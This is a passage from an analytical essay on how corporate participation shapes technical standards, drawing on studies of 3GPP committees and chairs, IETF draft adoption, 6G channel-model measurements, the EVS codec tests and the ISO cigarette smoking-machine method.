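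Outside meetings may also shape what companies invent. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) found that firms that met in consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the 3G standard. Some members of a working group may already have built on the same option before the group chooses one.

None of these studies compares the winning proposal with a better or worse alternative. An older study by Weiss and Sirbu (1990), which Leiponen summarises, came closer by examining how committees chose between technologies. A technology was more likely to be chosen if its backers were large and submitted many written contributions, while technical superiority made no significant difference. Weiss and Sirbu surveyed practitioners, so the result depends on how well participants could judge the technology they had argued over.

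### Finding four supporters

A work item needs four supporters, a rule meant to keep out proposals that serve only one company. A company with a good idea therefore needs partners. Bar and Leiponen (2014) studied how firms choose them in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, following 44 firms through the work items that the radio group started between 2000 and 2003. Each work item had a temporary committee of supporters, who shared the drafting for an average of about 13 months.

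Each committee member that a firm had never worked with lowered the firm's odds of joining by 77%, other things being equal. Each additional company that the firm could reach through the committee's members raised the odds by 17%, so firms would still work with a newcomer who brought useful connections. A company without past partners or a wide network would have found it hard to attract support.

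Of the 62 committees in the main analysis, 27 had exactly the four supporters a work item needed, so losing any one would have left them below the minimum. Bar and Leiponen could not observe proposals that failed to attract enough support, the cases in which a firm could influence a standard by withholding its support.

Bar and Leiponen also found that companies were more likely to join a committee when their patents covered different fields from those of the firm that had proposed the work, although the effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. They conclude that firms join more to learn and combine expertise than to fight rivals over the details. But the same pattern could weaken scrutiny, because the companies best able to criticise a technique may be its owner's closest competitors, which would be less likely to help draft the text. Those competitors could still object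 when the draft reached the full working group.

A small company could also take part. InterDigital, with 320 employees, supported 15 committees, while Ericsson supported 34. InterDigital declared more than 1,000 patents as potentially essential to the standards, which gave it a strong reason to pay for the work.

In a study of "just-in-time inventions", Bekkers and Kang (2013) matched the names of people who attended 3GPP meetings between 1999 and 2009 with the inventors named on essential patents. They argued that firms file patents shortly before a meeting and then send the inventors there to negotiate the technique into the standard. Ordinary caution may explain part of this pattern, because 3GPP publishes proposals before each meeting and a company that discloses an invention before filing may lose the right to patent it. But the practice shows how a company can use paid attendance to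 promote a particular technique. A firm that helps write a test method probably has a different incentive, which is to get a test that its own products pass.

### Who becomes a chair

Chairs influence every proposal because they decide which contributions the group will discuss and whether the members have reached consensus. Christopher Krebs, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told the Senate that leaders of 5G standards bodies who came from Huawei and China Mobile might be able to favour their own companies.

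Members of each working group elect its chair by secret ballot for a two-year term. A candidate needs a letter of support from their employer. A chair who moves to another company needs a new letter and the group's consent to stay. The chair and vice-chairs should come from different regions and different corporate groups if other candidates are available.

Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people win leadership posts because of who they are or whom they work for. Qualcomm and Intel were among the funders of Baron's research centre. Between 2014 and 2017, the 20 companies with the highest attendance across 3GPP and the IETF supplied 52% of 3GPP's attendees and 82% of its chairs. The chairs had also attended 113 earlier meetings on average, against 57 for attendees in general, and had more than three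 times as many recent patents.

To separate the two explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia compared the new chair in each of 110 appointments at 3GPP with the people who had attended the group's meetings in the previous year. Their estimates imply that, before adjusting for experience, an engineer from one of the five leading companies had about 3.6 times the odds of appointment of an engineer from a company outside the top 20. Adjusting for experience and patents reduced this to about 2.1 times, and the employer effects were no longer statistically significant. Adjusting also for the company's general involvement in standards, including how many of its staff had attended, reduced it to about 1.2 times.

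Baron and Kanevskaia conclude that individual experience and expertise are the main reasons for appointment. They find that employees of the leading companies have a significant advantage at the IETF, where people formally represent only themselves. They suggest that 3GPP may leave more room for individual merit because it openly balances representation.

Companies pay for their engineers' experience, so for the question of in-kind contributions, experience is part of the employer's influence. Attendance at a 3GPP meeting averages 37 hours per person in Baron and colleagues' data, so 113 meetings represent more than two years of full-time work. A company that wants a chair can improve its chances by sending the same capable engineer for a decade. The final adjustment also removes the effect of sending many colleagues, which is part of the effect of staff time. The figure of 3.6 therefore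 includes more of the effect of paid attendance than the figure of 1.2 does, although it also includes differences in talent.

Baron and Kanevskaia accept that they cannot separate ability from experience that an employer paid for. They reply that engineers can take this experience to another job. That limits a company's control, since a chair with a strong reputation risks damaging it by favouring their employer, and other firms would want to hire them.

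With only 110 appointments, the lack of a significant effect is also only weak evidence that there is no effect. After the adjustment for experience, the estimate for top-20 companies outside the leading five is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds than other firms have to about 2.6 times their odds.

Winning the chair also does not prove that a company uses it to steer decisions. Allegations of that kind reached a US court in the antitrust case *TruePosition v. Ericsson*, but 3GPP's governing bodies did not find that the chair's decisions had broken 3GPP's procedures. A stronger test would be a difference-in-differences comparison of how a company's proposals fared before and after one of its engineers took the chair.

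### Can anyone measure influence by counting contributions?

3GPP publishes its documents, so anyone can count how many each company submits. Baron and colleagues argue that contributions differ too much in kind for a simple count to rank companies, because some contain technical solutions and others are discussion papers or messages between committees. *Analyst Angle*, in the trade publication RCR Wireless, similarly notes that a change request can be anything from "a critical input to a spelling mistake".

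3GPP's categories largely support the objection. About half of all contributions are change requests, which are mostly maintenance. Another 9% are letters between committees, and the 14% classed as discussion documents include agendas, minutes and nominations for office.

| Type of change request, 1994–2012 | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrects an error or ambiguity | 58% |
| Repeats a correction made to an earlier release | 18% |
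| Adds a feature | 16% |
| Changes how a feature works | 4% |
| Makes an editorial change | 1% |
| Type missing | 4% |

Purely editorial change requests, such as spelling fixes, are rare, but about three-quarters of all requests are corrections. Ranking companies by the number of requests would therefore give a company credit for fixing its own errors. But removing an ambiguity from a conformance test can decide whether a phone passes, so a correction like that may affect a manufacturer more than a new feature does.

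Qualcomm has reasons to like this argument. Leiponen describes the company as focused on controlling technical standards to generate licensing revenue. It also looks minor in some counts. Bar and Leiponen found that it supported fewer radio committees than their sample's average of eight, even though it had declared more than 200 patents as essential. If courts or regulators judged a company's importance by its share of documents, Qualcomm would do badly. Baron and colleagues also use the size of 3GPP's output to answer critics who say mobile standards contain too many essential patents, a debate about royalties like those Qualcomm collects.

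The argument holds despite this conflict of interest because anyone can check it against public records. It also undermines Baron and colleagues' conclusion in the draft that 3GPP's procedures demonstrate an open process that selects contributions on technical merit. The procedures show that members may object and vote, but not that the better proposal wins. If document counts are too crude to prove that large firms have undue influence, they can't rule it out either.

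Counts miss some influence, because a company whose engineers block a rival's proposal by objecting to it does not appear as an author. The available counts are also old, as the data on contributions stop in 2013, before the main work on 5G, and the data on chairs stop in early 2019. The mix of companies has changed since the early 3G years, and *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes Chinese companies' growing participation, which has worried many Western governments. Shares from the years of Ericsson, Nokia and Motorola are therefore a poor guide to who writes the rules for 5G or 6G.

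A better study of measurement methods could use the same records but cover only the specifications that RAN4 and RAN5 maintain. It would exclude editorial changes and repeated corrections, and link each proposal to its later revisions so that an idea counts once. It would then compare how often each company's ideas were adopted, and how much they changed beforehand, with the number of engineers the company had at the meetings. Meeting reports would help identify who objected.

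## Employers and the adoption of drafts at the IETF

3GPP's members are mostly companies, and the engineers at its meetings represent the organizations that sent them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list, submit a proposal or attend one of its three main meetings a year. According to *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a contribution ordinarily represents the contributor's own opinion and not necessarily their employer's. *HTTP Cookies* (2001), an account of the IETF's work on the browser cookie specification, describes the same custom and adds that participants should judge proposals on technical merit alone.

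Many of these individuals work for companies with a stake in the result. Simcoe and Waguespack write that contributors are typically software engineers employed by firms, and that some write proposals as part of their job. Perkins and colleagues point out that taking part in an open process still requires time, money, travel and an employer's support. Companies therefore give the IETF paid staff time, as they do 3GPP, but the IETF treats it as the work of private individuals.

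### From draft to published standard

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can post and that expires after six months unless its authors revise it. Before a draft can become a standard, a working group normally has to adopt it as part of the group's own work. Individuals are still named as authors after adoption, so the engineers who wrote the first version can keep writing the text.

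*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) describes the later steps. The working group's chair decides when the participants have reached "rough consensus", which the IETF does not formally define but which implies support from well over half of the active participants. After a last call for comments within the group, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a board of about twenty experienced participants, reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments. If the board is satisfied, the IETF publishes the draft as an RFC (originally short for "Request for Comments"), which companies are free to ignore.

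*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) reports that working groups adopt around 20% of drafts and that around 75% of adopted drafts become RFCs. Out of every 100 drafts, about 80 therefore fail before adoption and five fail afterwards, so a company that wants its method in a standard has most to gain by influencing adoption.

The IETF officially rejects few drafts. Authors can keep revising an unpopular draft for as long as they like, and Simcoe and Waguespack found a few that went through 30 or more revisions. Most unpublished drafts stop after a few rounds because their authors give up. An employer that pays for another year of work can keep a draft under revision after an unpaid author would have abandoned it.

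Seeing a draft through to publication has become more expensive. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. If a draft took a tenth of one engineer's time throughout, at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, the labour would have cost about $32,000 at the 2001 pace and about $80,000 at the 2020 pace. A large equipment maker would hardly notice the difference, but a small company or a university group might.

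### Who the central participants work for

Khare and colleagues used the IETF's public records to study who connects the participants in its discussions. They collected 2.1 million emails and the details of 32,872 drafts from 2000 to 2019, and matched the senders' many addresses to 44,741 people. They built a network of 22,138 people from about a million emails, linking two people whenever one replied to the other on a public list.

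They measured influence by betweenness centrality, which is high for people who lie on many of the shortest paths between others in the network. Suppose two engineers discuss only routing, two others discuss only security, and a fifth corresponds with all four. Every path between the routing pair and the security pair runs through the fifth engineer, who would score highest even if the others wrote more emails.

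The top 10% of participants on this measure sent 43.75% of the emails on average. From 2010 to 2019, they wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts. The IETF became less dependent on its best-connected people, however. Removing the top 5% from the network would have shrunk its largest connected part by more than half in 2000–2004, but by only about 15% in 2015–2019.

Many of the leading authors work for a few companies. Khare and colleagues also ranked authors by their position in a network of draft co-authors. Of the 915 authors in the top fifth for 2015–2019, 342 (37%) were affiliated with ten organisations, and about 253 (28%) with Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper, which all sell network equipment. McQuistin and colleagues found that Huawei and Google had become more influential in recent years, while Nokia and Microsoft had become less so.

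These numbers show that a few companies employ many of the IETF's central people, but not that those people act together. Two Cisco engineers can disagree on a mailing list, and in a network built from replies, their argument would look the same as a joint campaign. Authors from competing companies also often write together. The number of drafts with authors from more than one organisation rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019.

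### Does the employer help a draft?

Khare and colleagues next tried to predict which drafts a working group would adopt. Their data covered 11,632 drafts, of which groups had adopted 17%. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a draft's features into a probability of adoption. The features included the authors' centrality, the number of emails they had sent, their years of activity and, for each of the 20 most influential organisations, whether any author worked there. The researchers fitted the model on 70% of the drafts, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

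The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for several versions of the model. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen adopted draft above a randomly chosen unadopted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (always predicts the more common outcome) | 0.500 |
| Authors' employers | 0.605 |
| Authors' centrality | 0.655 |
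| Share of authors among the most central participants | 0.663 |
| All features except the text of emails | 0.692 |
| All features and the text of emails | 0.744 |

An author's employer helps somewhat in predicting whether a draft will be adopted, but less than the authors' connections do. Even the model with the most features would rank about a quarter of the pairs of drafts wrongly, so adoption also depends heavily on factors the model doesn't include.

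A second regression estimated the weight of each feature while holding the others constant. Having an author from Cisco, AT&T, Juniper or Alcatel-Lucent raised a draft's predicted chance of adoption, while having one from China Mobile lowered it. Cisco had the largest weight of any company, 0.130, compared with 0.169 for the centrality of the most influential author.

Those weights measure the effect of one standard deviation of a feature, which is hard to interpret for a yes-or-no feature such as whether a draft has a Cisco author. If a tenth of drafts had one, the standard deviation would be 0.3, and the log-odds of adoption would be 0.130 ÷ 0.3, or 0.43, higher for those drafts. A draft with a 17% chance of adoption would then have a 24% chance with a Cisco author. The true share of drafts with Cisco authors may differ, but the advantage is probably large enough to matter to a company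 that submits hundreds of drafts.

Huawei is not among the companies with a statistically significant weight, although it employed many of the most influential authors. If its drafts really did no better than other companies' drafts, Huawei was like the large firm in the earlier example, which gained most of its share of the text by submitting more proposals.

Khare and colleagues conclude that working for a prominent organisation increases an author's chance of having a draft adopted, but their evidence does not establish this because the model has no independent measure of quality. Cisco may hire better protocol designers, or its engineers may know what a group wants before they write. China Mobile's negative weight could reflect bias against the company, less experienced authors or a choice of unpopular topics.

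The model might also understate an employer's effect, because adjusting for the engineers' connections removes a benefit that their employers paid for. Baron and Kanevskaia's estimates for 3GPP chairs have the same limitation.

### When people change employers

Engineers who change jobs allow a better comparison, because the person stays the same while the employer changes. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. Changing affiliation briefly increased a person's output and engagement. It also raised the chance that an RFC would be published, but slowed its publication.

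One explanation is that a new employer gives the engineer time to finish drafts that would otherwise have been abandoned. Suppose an engineer would have published eight drafts after two years each, and the new employer's support lets them publish two more after five years each. Publications rise from eight to ten, and the average time rises from 2 to 2.6 years, although no draft took longer than it would have otherwise. The cause could also run the other way, since a company may hire someone because their draft is already doing well.

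According to the slides for the paper, affiliations could be found for only 30,096 people (40.8%), of whom 3,658 changed affiliation. The slides also describe the concentration of participation among organisations as roughly stable, even though the number of individuals has fallen.

Affiliation is difficult to track partly because the IETF treats it as a personal detail. According to *Report from the IAB Workshop on Analyzing IETF Data (AID) 2021* (ten Oever, Cath and colleagues, 2022, RFC 9307), participants type their affiliation into an open text field and spell it in different ways. Perkins and colleagues counted 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in the IETF's database in May 2026. Researchers can merge these spellings but cannot recover information that nobody entered. For example, a consultant whose client wants a particular method may be listed as independent, and an analysis of employers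 would then miss the client's influence.

Mergers provide stronger evidence of an employer's influence than ordinary job changes do, because most of the staff did not choose their new employer. According to ten Oever and colleagues, Baron and Kanevskaia found that when a large organisation absorbs a small one, the small organisation's people become significantly more likely to chair an IETF working group. A takeover is unlikely to make engineers suddenly more skilled, so the new employer probably helps them, through its reputation or by paying for more of their time. However, the acquirer might have bought the company for its promising engineers, which would make the employer's effect look larger than it is.

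The IETF limits how many seats one employer may hold on the committee that selects its senior leaders, but working groups put forward their own chairs and an area director approves them. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of chairs were already in the best-connected fifth of the email network in the year before their first appointment, and that their influence grew in the year after. None of these studies tests whether chairs favour methods that suit their employers.

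### What the hidden names reveal about adoption

The natural experiment described earlier, in which IETF staff replaced some authors' names with "et al.", helps show when a well-known name matters. Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts submitted by individuals and 1,326 that belonged to working groups. In their 2009 manuscript, an individual draft had a 5.5% chance of publication if all its authors' names were visible and none was a current or former chair. Having a chair among the visible names raised that chance by about 10 percentage points, and hiding the chair's name lowered it by 6.6 points.

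Hiding the name made no difference to drafts that working groups had already adopted, 47% of which became RFCs. Reputation therefore seems to help most before adoption, when drafts compete for readers and most of them fail.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because staff hid a chair's name on only 127 individual drafts. Anyone could also find the missing name by opening the document. When Simcoe and Waguespack added the number of RFCs that the authors had already published, this track record explained the effect and the chair's title no longer did, so readers may have been responding to the authors' experience rather than the chair's position.

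The experiment does not isolate the employer's effect. The emails listed authors' names, but their affiliations appeared on the front page of the draft, which staff did not alter. Some readers would have known where a famous engineer worked, so hiding the name may have hidden the company too. As at 3GPP, engineers take their reputations with them when they resign, so paying for them to attend is a less secure investment than a seat that belongs to the company.

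### Commercial participation and delay

Simcoe's study of committees (*American Economic Review*, 2012) examined what happened as businesses moved into the IETF. The private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Standards also took longer to finish over this period, and Simcoe asked whether conflicts between commercial interests were the cause.

Simcoe's model starts with a committee in which each member sponsors one technology and everyone must agree on a winner. A member accepts a rival's proposal if

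π + γb ≥ βV

where π is what the member gains if the rival's technology becomes the standard, b is the cost to the rival of a concession, γ is the fraction of that cost that reaches the member as a benefit, and βV is the value of holding out for another round. Suppose holding out is worth 10 and the rival's technology is worth 7. The member needs a concession worth 3. If concessions lose nothing in transfer (γ = 1), the rival pays 3, but if half the value is lost (γ = 0.5), the rival has to pay 6. The rival may prefer to wait, and the committee then argues for longer than is good for its members as a whole.

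Simcoe's model predicts longer delays when members have more to gain from winning or more to lose by compromising. To test this, he collected 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

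A correlation between this ratio and delay would be weak evidence that commercial conflict slows standards, because commercially important technology may also be more complicated. Simcoe therefore used a difference-in-differences design that compares standards with informational and experimental RFCs. These go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but companies have less reason to fight over them because they do not carry the IETF's endorsement. Complexity or a slow chair should delay both types, while commercial conflict should delay the standards more.

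Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies 234 extra days, or about eight months. Simcoe's estimate was 5.4 days per point when he compared documents from the same working group, and 4.2 days when he looked at standards alone.

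Authors sometimes move a controversial proposal out of the standards process and publish it as an informational document, which weakens the comparison. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a prospective standard before it became an informational RFC. Simcoe tried to correct for such moves by inferring authors' original intent from the number of formal requirement words, such as "MUST", in a draft's first version. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days per point, so the basic result probably does not exaggerate the delay.

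Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than those with only commercial authors, again relative to the other documents. Simcoe suggests such authors have less to offer in a compromise, because they cannot trade patent licences or support a company's proposal in another group. In the comparison within working groups, the difference shrank to about three months and was no longer statistically significant.

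The study provides good evidence that commercial participation changes how a committee behaves, but it measures how long the committee took, not whose technology won. Delay can still favour firms with the money to wait, because a university researcher with a two-year grant may have to stop work on a method while a company's engineers continue to argue for theirs.

### Two measurements of an internet connection

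Companies sometimes bring the IETF technology that they already use. Google did this with SPDY, which became the web protocol HTTP/2, and later with QUIC, a newer way of moving data across the internet. In *Collaboration in the IETF* (2021), Welzl, Oepen and colleagues ask whether the IETF's collaboration is still "real" when large companies deploy technology before proposing it as a standard. QUIC spent five years in the standards process before publication in May 2021, which gave other participants time to ask for changes.

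Two measurement methods from the IETF's IP Performance Metrics working group would be good places to look for the same pattern. RFC 9097 specifies how to measure an internet connection's capacity, or how much data it can carry. Apple staff led a draft on measuring responsiveness, or how quickly a connection reacts while it is busy. For example, a connection can complete 1,200 round trips in a minute if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only 120 if each takes 500 milliseconds.

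A connection that carries a gigabit per second may still take half a second to respond when equipment along the route stores too much waiting data. An operator that sells fast lines would therefore look better on a test of capacity than on a test of responsiveness, while a company that sells devices for video calls has an interest in exposing slow responses.

The two methods measure different things, so the group did not have to choose between them. Any influence from employers would more likely be in the details of each procedure, such as how long the test runs, how many connections it opens and how it averages the results. Researchers could use the IETF's public archives to compare drafts with final texts, as described earlier, and could include any software that the authors' employers already used in the comparison. If an objection led a company to change its program, the group influenced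 the company. The software probably influenced the standard if the text kept returning to what the program already did, despite workable alternatives.

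## Test laboratories and field measurements

Anyone with a computer can try out an IETF proposal, but other methods need rooftop antennas, soundproof rooms or smoking machines. Standards bodies rarely own such equipment, so they depend on members that do. Those members decide which methods the group can try, and the numbers in the standard often come from their results.

The effects of firms' contributions vary a great deal. 3GPP relied on companies' measurements to model radio signals and on their laboratories to help choose a speech-encoding method, and competitors could check much of each other's work. ISO took its method for measuring tar and nicotine largely from the tobacco industry, and the method produced figures well below what smokers inhaled.

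### What a channel model does

Companies must choose between mobile network designs before anyone builds one, so their engineers compare the designs in simulations. A simulation needs a channel model, which describes what happens to a radio signal between the base station and the phone. The signal weakens with distance. It also bounces off buildings, so several copies reach the phone at slightly different times and from different directions. The model has formulas for how much the signal weakens (path loss), how far apart the copies arrive in time (delay spread) and how wide a range of directions they come from (angular spread).

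3GPP publishes its channel model in a report called TR 38.901, which covers frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz and settings such as city streets, offices and factories. The formulas are statistical. For a phone on a city street with a clear view of the base station, the current formula for the typical angular spread at the phone is

log10(spread in degrees) = 1.66 − 0.07 × log10(1 + f)

where f is the frequency in gigahertz. At 13 GHz this gives about 38 degrees. Each simulated phone gets a random value around that figure, and about two-thirds of them get a spread between 20 and 73 degrees.

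A design that sends several streams of data at once tends to do better when signals arrive from many directions. Changing this formula can therefore affect which of two rival designs looks better, just as changing a scoring rule can affect which AI system ranks first. Many of the companies that supply the measurements behind the formulas also sell the designs.

### Who measured the 6G frequencies

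6G networks may use frequencies between 7 and 24 GHz, but 3GPP had little data on that range. According to *Overview of 3GPP Release 19 Study on Channel Modeling Enhancements* (Poddar, Gold and colleagues, 2025), more than 80% of the data behind 3GPP's channel model came from below 6 GHz or above 24 GHz. 3GPP began a study in December 2023 to check the model against new measurements and finished it in June 2025.

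*Measurement Campaigns, Datasets, and Curve Fitting Used by 3GPP* (Poddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 20 contributing companies, among them network suppliers such as Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Samsung, operators such as AT&T, BT and Vodafone, and the test-equipment makers Anritsu, Keysight and Rohde & Schwarz. Universities are mostly listed with a company. For example, New York University worked with Sharp and Nokia, and Southeast University in China worked with China Telecom.

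For some settings, very few members had data to offer. Only Qualcomm supplied new path-loss measurements for rural areas, at 3.4 and 13 GHz. 3GPP concluded that the evidence supported the existing rural formula and kept it, though the only new evidence for that formula in the 7–24 GHz band was Qualcomm's 13 GHz data. For suburbs, 3GPP raised the upper limit of the path-loss formula from 6 GHz to 37 GHz. Ericsson had measured suburban path loss up to 37 GHz, and nobody else on the suburban list had measured above 28 GHz. Both decisions may be right, but no other company had the data to challenge them.

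Where data were scarce or contradictory, 3GPP kept the old formulas, as it did for path loss in large urban cells, delay spread in factories and angular spreads in offices. The factory decision rested on two new sets of delay-spread measurements, and Nokia was involved in both. A company that likes an existing number therefore doesn't need to measure anything, but one that wants to change it has to pay for a measurement campaign and may also need others to reach a similar result.

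### Combining measurements that disagree

The new measurements often disagreed. On city streets with a clear view of the base station, Samsung found a typical angular spread of about 13 degrees at 13.5 GHz, while Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) found about 42 degrees at 13 GHz. The two groups measured different streets with different bandwidths. Each contributor also processed its own data and gave 3GPP only the final statistics, so nobody can tell from the shared figures how much of the gap came from the processing.

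3GPP pooled the new results with the older ones and sorted them into three groups: below 6 GHz, 6 to 24 GHz, and above 24 GHz. For most of the updated formulas, it then fitted a line or took an average, giving each group a third of the total weight and every data point within a group equal weight. A point in a group of 10 would therefore count four times as much as a point in a group of 40.

This rule had a large effect on the angular-spread formula.

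| Formula for city streets with a clear view | Typical angular spread at 13 GHz |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 43° |
| Line through the new 6–24 GHz data only | 22° |
| Formula that 3GPP adopted | 38° |

The new data pointed to a spread half as wide as the old model's, but the published formula moved only about a quarter of the way toward it. 3GPP held back because it wanted one formula that ran smoothly across all frequencies. The rule also limits any single contributor's influence on the model, because one extreme result from a company would barely change the formula.

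Members can still increase their weight in the fit by submitting more points. The China Telecom group reported this spread at three frequencies and Huawei at one, so the China Telecom group's results counted three times as much, regardless of how many locations each had measured. Simulated data counted as much as measured data. More than 20 of the older points came from Samsung's ray tracing, which calculates how radio waves would travel through a digital map of a real place. Those simulations gave spreads of about 40 degrees or more, whereas four measurements by Aalto University in Finland gave about 10 to 20 degrees. Because a simulated point costs much less than a field measurement, a rule that counts them equally favours whoever runs the most simulations. Samsung submitted its points years before 3GPP chose this rule, so it can't have produced them to exploit it.

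The curve fits for several of these parameters came from Sharp, Nokia, Ericsson, Apple and BUPT, all of which had also supplied data. This would be a serious conflict of interest in a closed process, but 3GPP posted a spreadsheet with the contributed values, their sources and the weighting method, so any competitor can redo the fit. The spreadsheet covers only the parameters that changed, so anyone checking a decision to leave a formula unchanged has to go back to the original submissions. Poddar and colleagues are also insiders, from Sharp, BUPT and the New Zealand operator Spark, and outsiders do not seem to have reviewed the exercise.

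A researcher could use the spreadsheet to test directly for steering by removing one company's points, refitting each formula to see how much it changed, and repeating this for every company. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would show how much each company's contribution affected the result, but not what the company would have gained from the difference.

### Choosing a speech codec

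3GPP needed laboratories for a different reason when it chose a codec for Enhanced Voice Services (EVS). A codec is software that compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Engineers judge a codec's quality largely by asking people to rate recordings, which takes quiet rooms, speech in several languages and many listeners.

Thirteen companies entered codecs for the first round, called qualification. The 3GPP report *Codec for Enhanced Voice Services (EVS); Performance characterization* (2015), published by the European standards institute ETSI, describes the tests. Each codec went through 12 listening experiments, each run once in the company's own laboratory and once in a laboratory drawn at random from those of the other 12 companies. Dynastat, a testing firm that had not entered a codec, processed all the speech samples so that the tests were blind, and analysed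 the scores. Blinding would have made it hard for a laboratory to favour its employer's codec, and half of the evidence came from a competitor's laboratory.

3GPP could also have used this design to measure how much it helps a company to run its own tests. It could have subtracted each codec's score in the randomly chosen laboratory from its score in the company's own laboratory and averaged the difference over the 13 companies. The two runs used different languages, which would have made the comparison less clear, but random assignment should average out much of that effect. Readers cannot do this calculation from ETSI's report, which omits the qualification scores because they belong to codecs that differ from the final one.

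3GPP tested all 13 codecs against 296 requirements in two languages, and each codec passed more than 95% of them. In March 2013, 3GPP advanced only the top five. Because the requirements had hardly separated the candidates, the choice must have depended on finer differences, and a small bias could have mattered more at that stage than at any other.

### What happened to the rivals

Several of the losing companies formed alliances around the five qualified codecs. When the groups examined the technical descriptions, they saw that all five used very similar coding principles. In September 2013, 12 companies, including Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, agreed to merge the best parts into a single candidate.

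The final selection therefore had one entrant, but 3GPP ran the planned tests anyway. Independent firms, Dynastat, DELTA and Mesaqin.com, now did all the listening tests, and Audio Research Labs cross-checked the processing. The three testing firms ran 24 experiments in two languages each, with 32 untrained listeners per test, and checked 389 requirements in both languages.

Testing each requirement in two languages helped to separate real faults from chance. A codec exactly as good as the standard it had to match would still fail a statistical test at the 95% confidence level about once in 20 attempts. It would fail the same requirement in both languages by chance about once in 400, or about once across the whole list of requirements. The EVS codec failed two requirements in both languages, and one of those failures was caused by a software bug, which the developers fixed. 3GPP chose the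 codec in August 2014.

To enter the final round, companies had to pay for its tests, submit source code and declare their patents. The selection tests and a later set of tests on the finished codec together cost more than €1 million, or at least €83,000 each if 12 companies had split the cost equally. Ericsson or Samsung could easily afford that, but a university group with a good codec might not. The qualification round was even harder on outsiders because each entrant had to have a laboratory. Once a company had entered, blinding and independent analysis made it difficult to buy a better score.

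3GPP had used similar safeguards in its audio codec tests a decade earlier. 3GPP (2004) had two laboratories duplicate the processing of samples to check that it was correct. A listening laboratory reported to 3GPP that it could not analyse its own results because it did not know which codec was which. It also found a problem that blinding does not solve. In the tests of damaged transmissions, the pattern of errors was different for every codec, so some listeners may have heard one codec under easier conditions than another. For IVAS, a later codec for immersive sound, 3GPP again planned for the companies with candidates to fund the tests.

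Blinding also could not affect the choice of what to test. The EVS requirements specified the background noises, data rates and amounts of lost data under which a codec had to perform. 3GPP's working group on codecs, in which the competing companies were free to take part, wrote the test plans. A company whose codec coped well with street noise would have had a reason to ask for more street-noise tests. ETSI's report does not list who proposed each requirement, although a researcher might be able to find out from 3GPP's meeting records.

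### Measuring tar with a machine

Cigarette testing is a clearer example of an industry influencing test conditions. A machine draws puffs through a cigarette and traps the smoke on a filter pad, and technicians measure the tar and nicotine. Under the traditional ISO method, the machine takes one two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute, according to *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*. ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, maintains the method.

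Much of the technical work came from CORESTA, a research organisation that tobacco companies dominate. It developed methods, organised trials between laboratories and sent the results to ISO for approval. Internal company documents made public through US lawsuits show that in 1993 a Philip Morris employee in Europe estimated that the industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee, and advised colleagues to do the technical work in CORESTA and then get ISO's endorsement. At the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa, only seven of the 52 people present identified themselves as representing a national standards body.

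CORESTA's control of the experimental work also kept outsiders out of early decisions about the methods. Its scientific commission noted in 1996 that government laboratories wanted more say in the smoking methods. For hand-rolled cigarettes, it planned to settle the method itself and then perhaps invite government laboratories to help validate it. At that stage, a laboratory can show that a method gives consistent results, but it is too late to argue for a different one.

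One episode comes close to steering as defined earlier. The European Community had set a limit of 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette. According to a 1993 Philip Morris memo, the company had anticipated the limit and assembled a team covering 23 markets to harmonise national test methods. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 milligram, which brought Marlboro from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5, below the limit, without any change to the cigarette.

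Bialous and Yach used such documents in a 2001 article in *Tobacco Control* to argue that the industry was in effect setting ISO's tobacco standards. Baker (2014) objects that they relied on a few selective quotations. This reply, *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, appeared in a tobacco research institute's journal. A government agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, specified the first smoking-machine standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published a similar one. Baker also notes that tar readings from national methods had differed by about 10%, and that ISO adopted the common method in 1991 after extensive comparisons between laboratories.

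The two accounts are compatible. A common method needed some figure, and many laboratories could agree on one that also suited Philip Morris. But Baker's chronology weakens the broader claim that the industry's laboratories caused the world to adopt an unrealistic test, because regulators might well have adopted something similar without CORESTA.

### What the machine missed

Many cigarettes have ventilation holes in the filter that dilute the smoke with air. The ISO machine leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips, and they also take bigger and more frequent puffs. Health-e News' *'Mild' cigarettes deliberately made to fool machine tests* (2006) reported on documents from British American Tobacco, whose own research found that smokers typically inhaled twice the volume of smoke that the machine drew.

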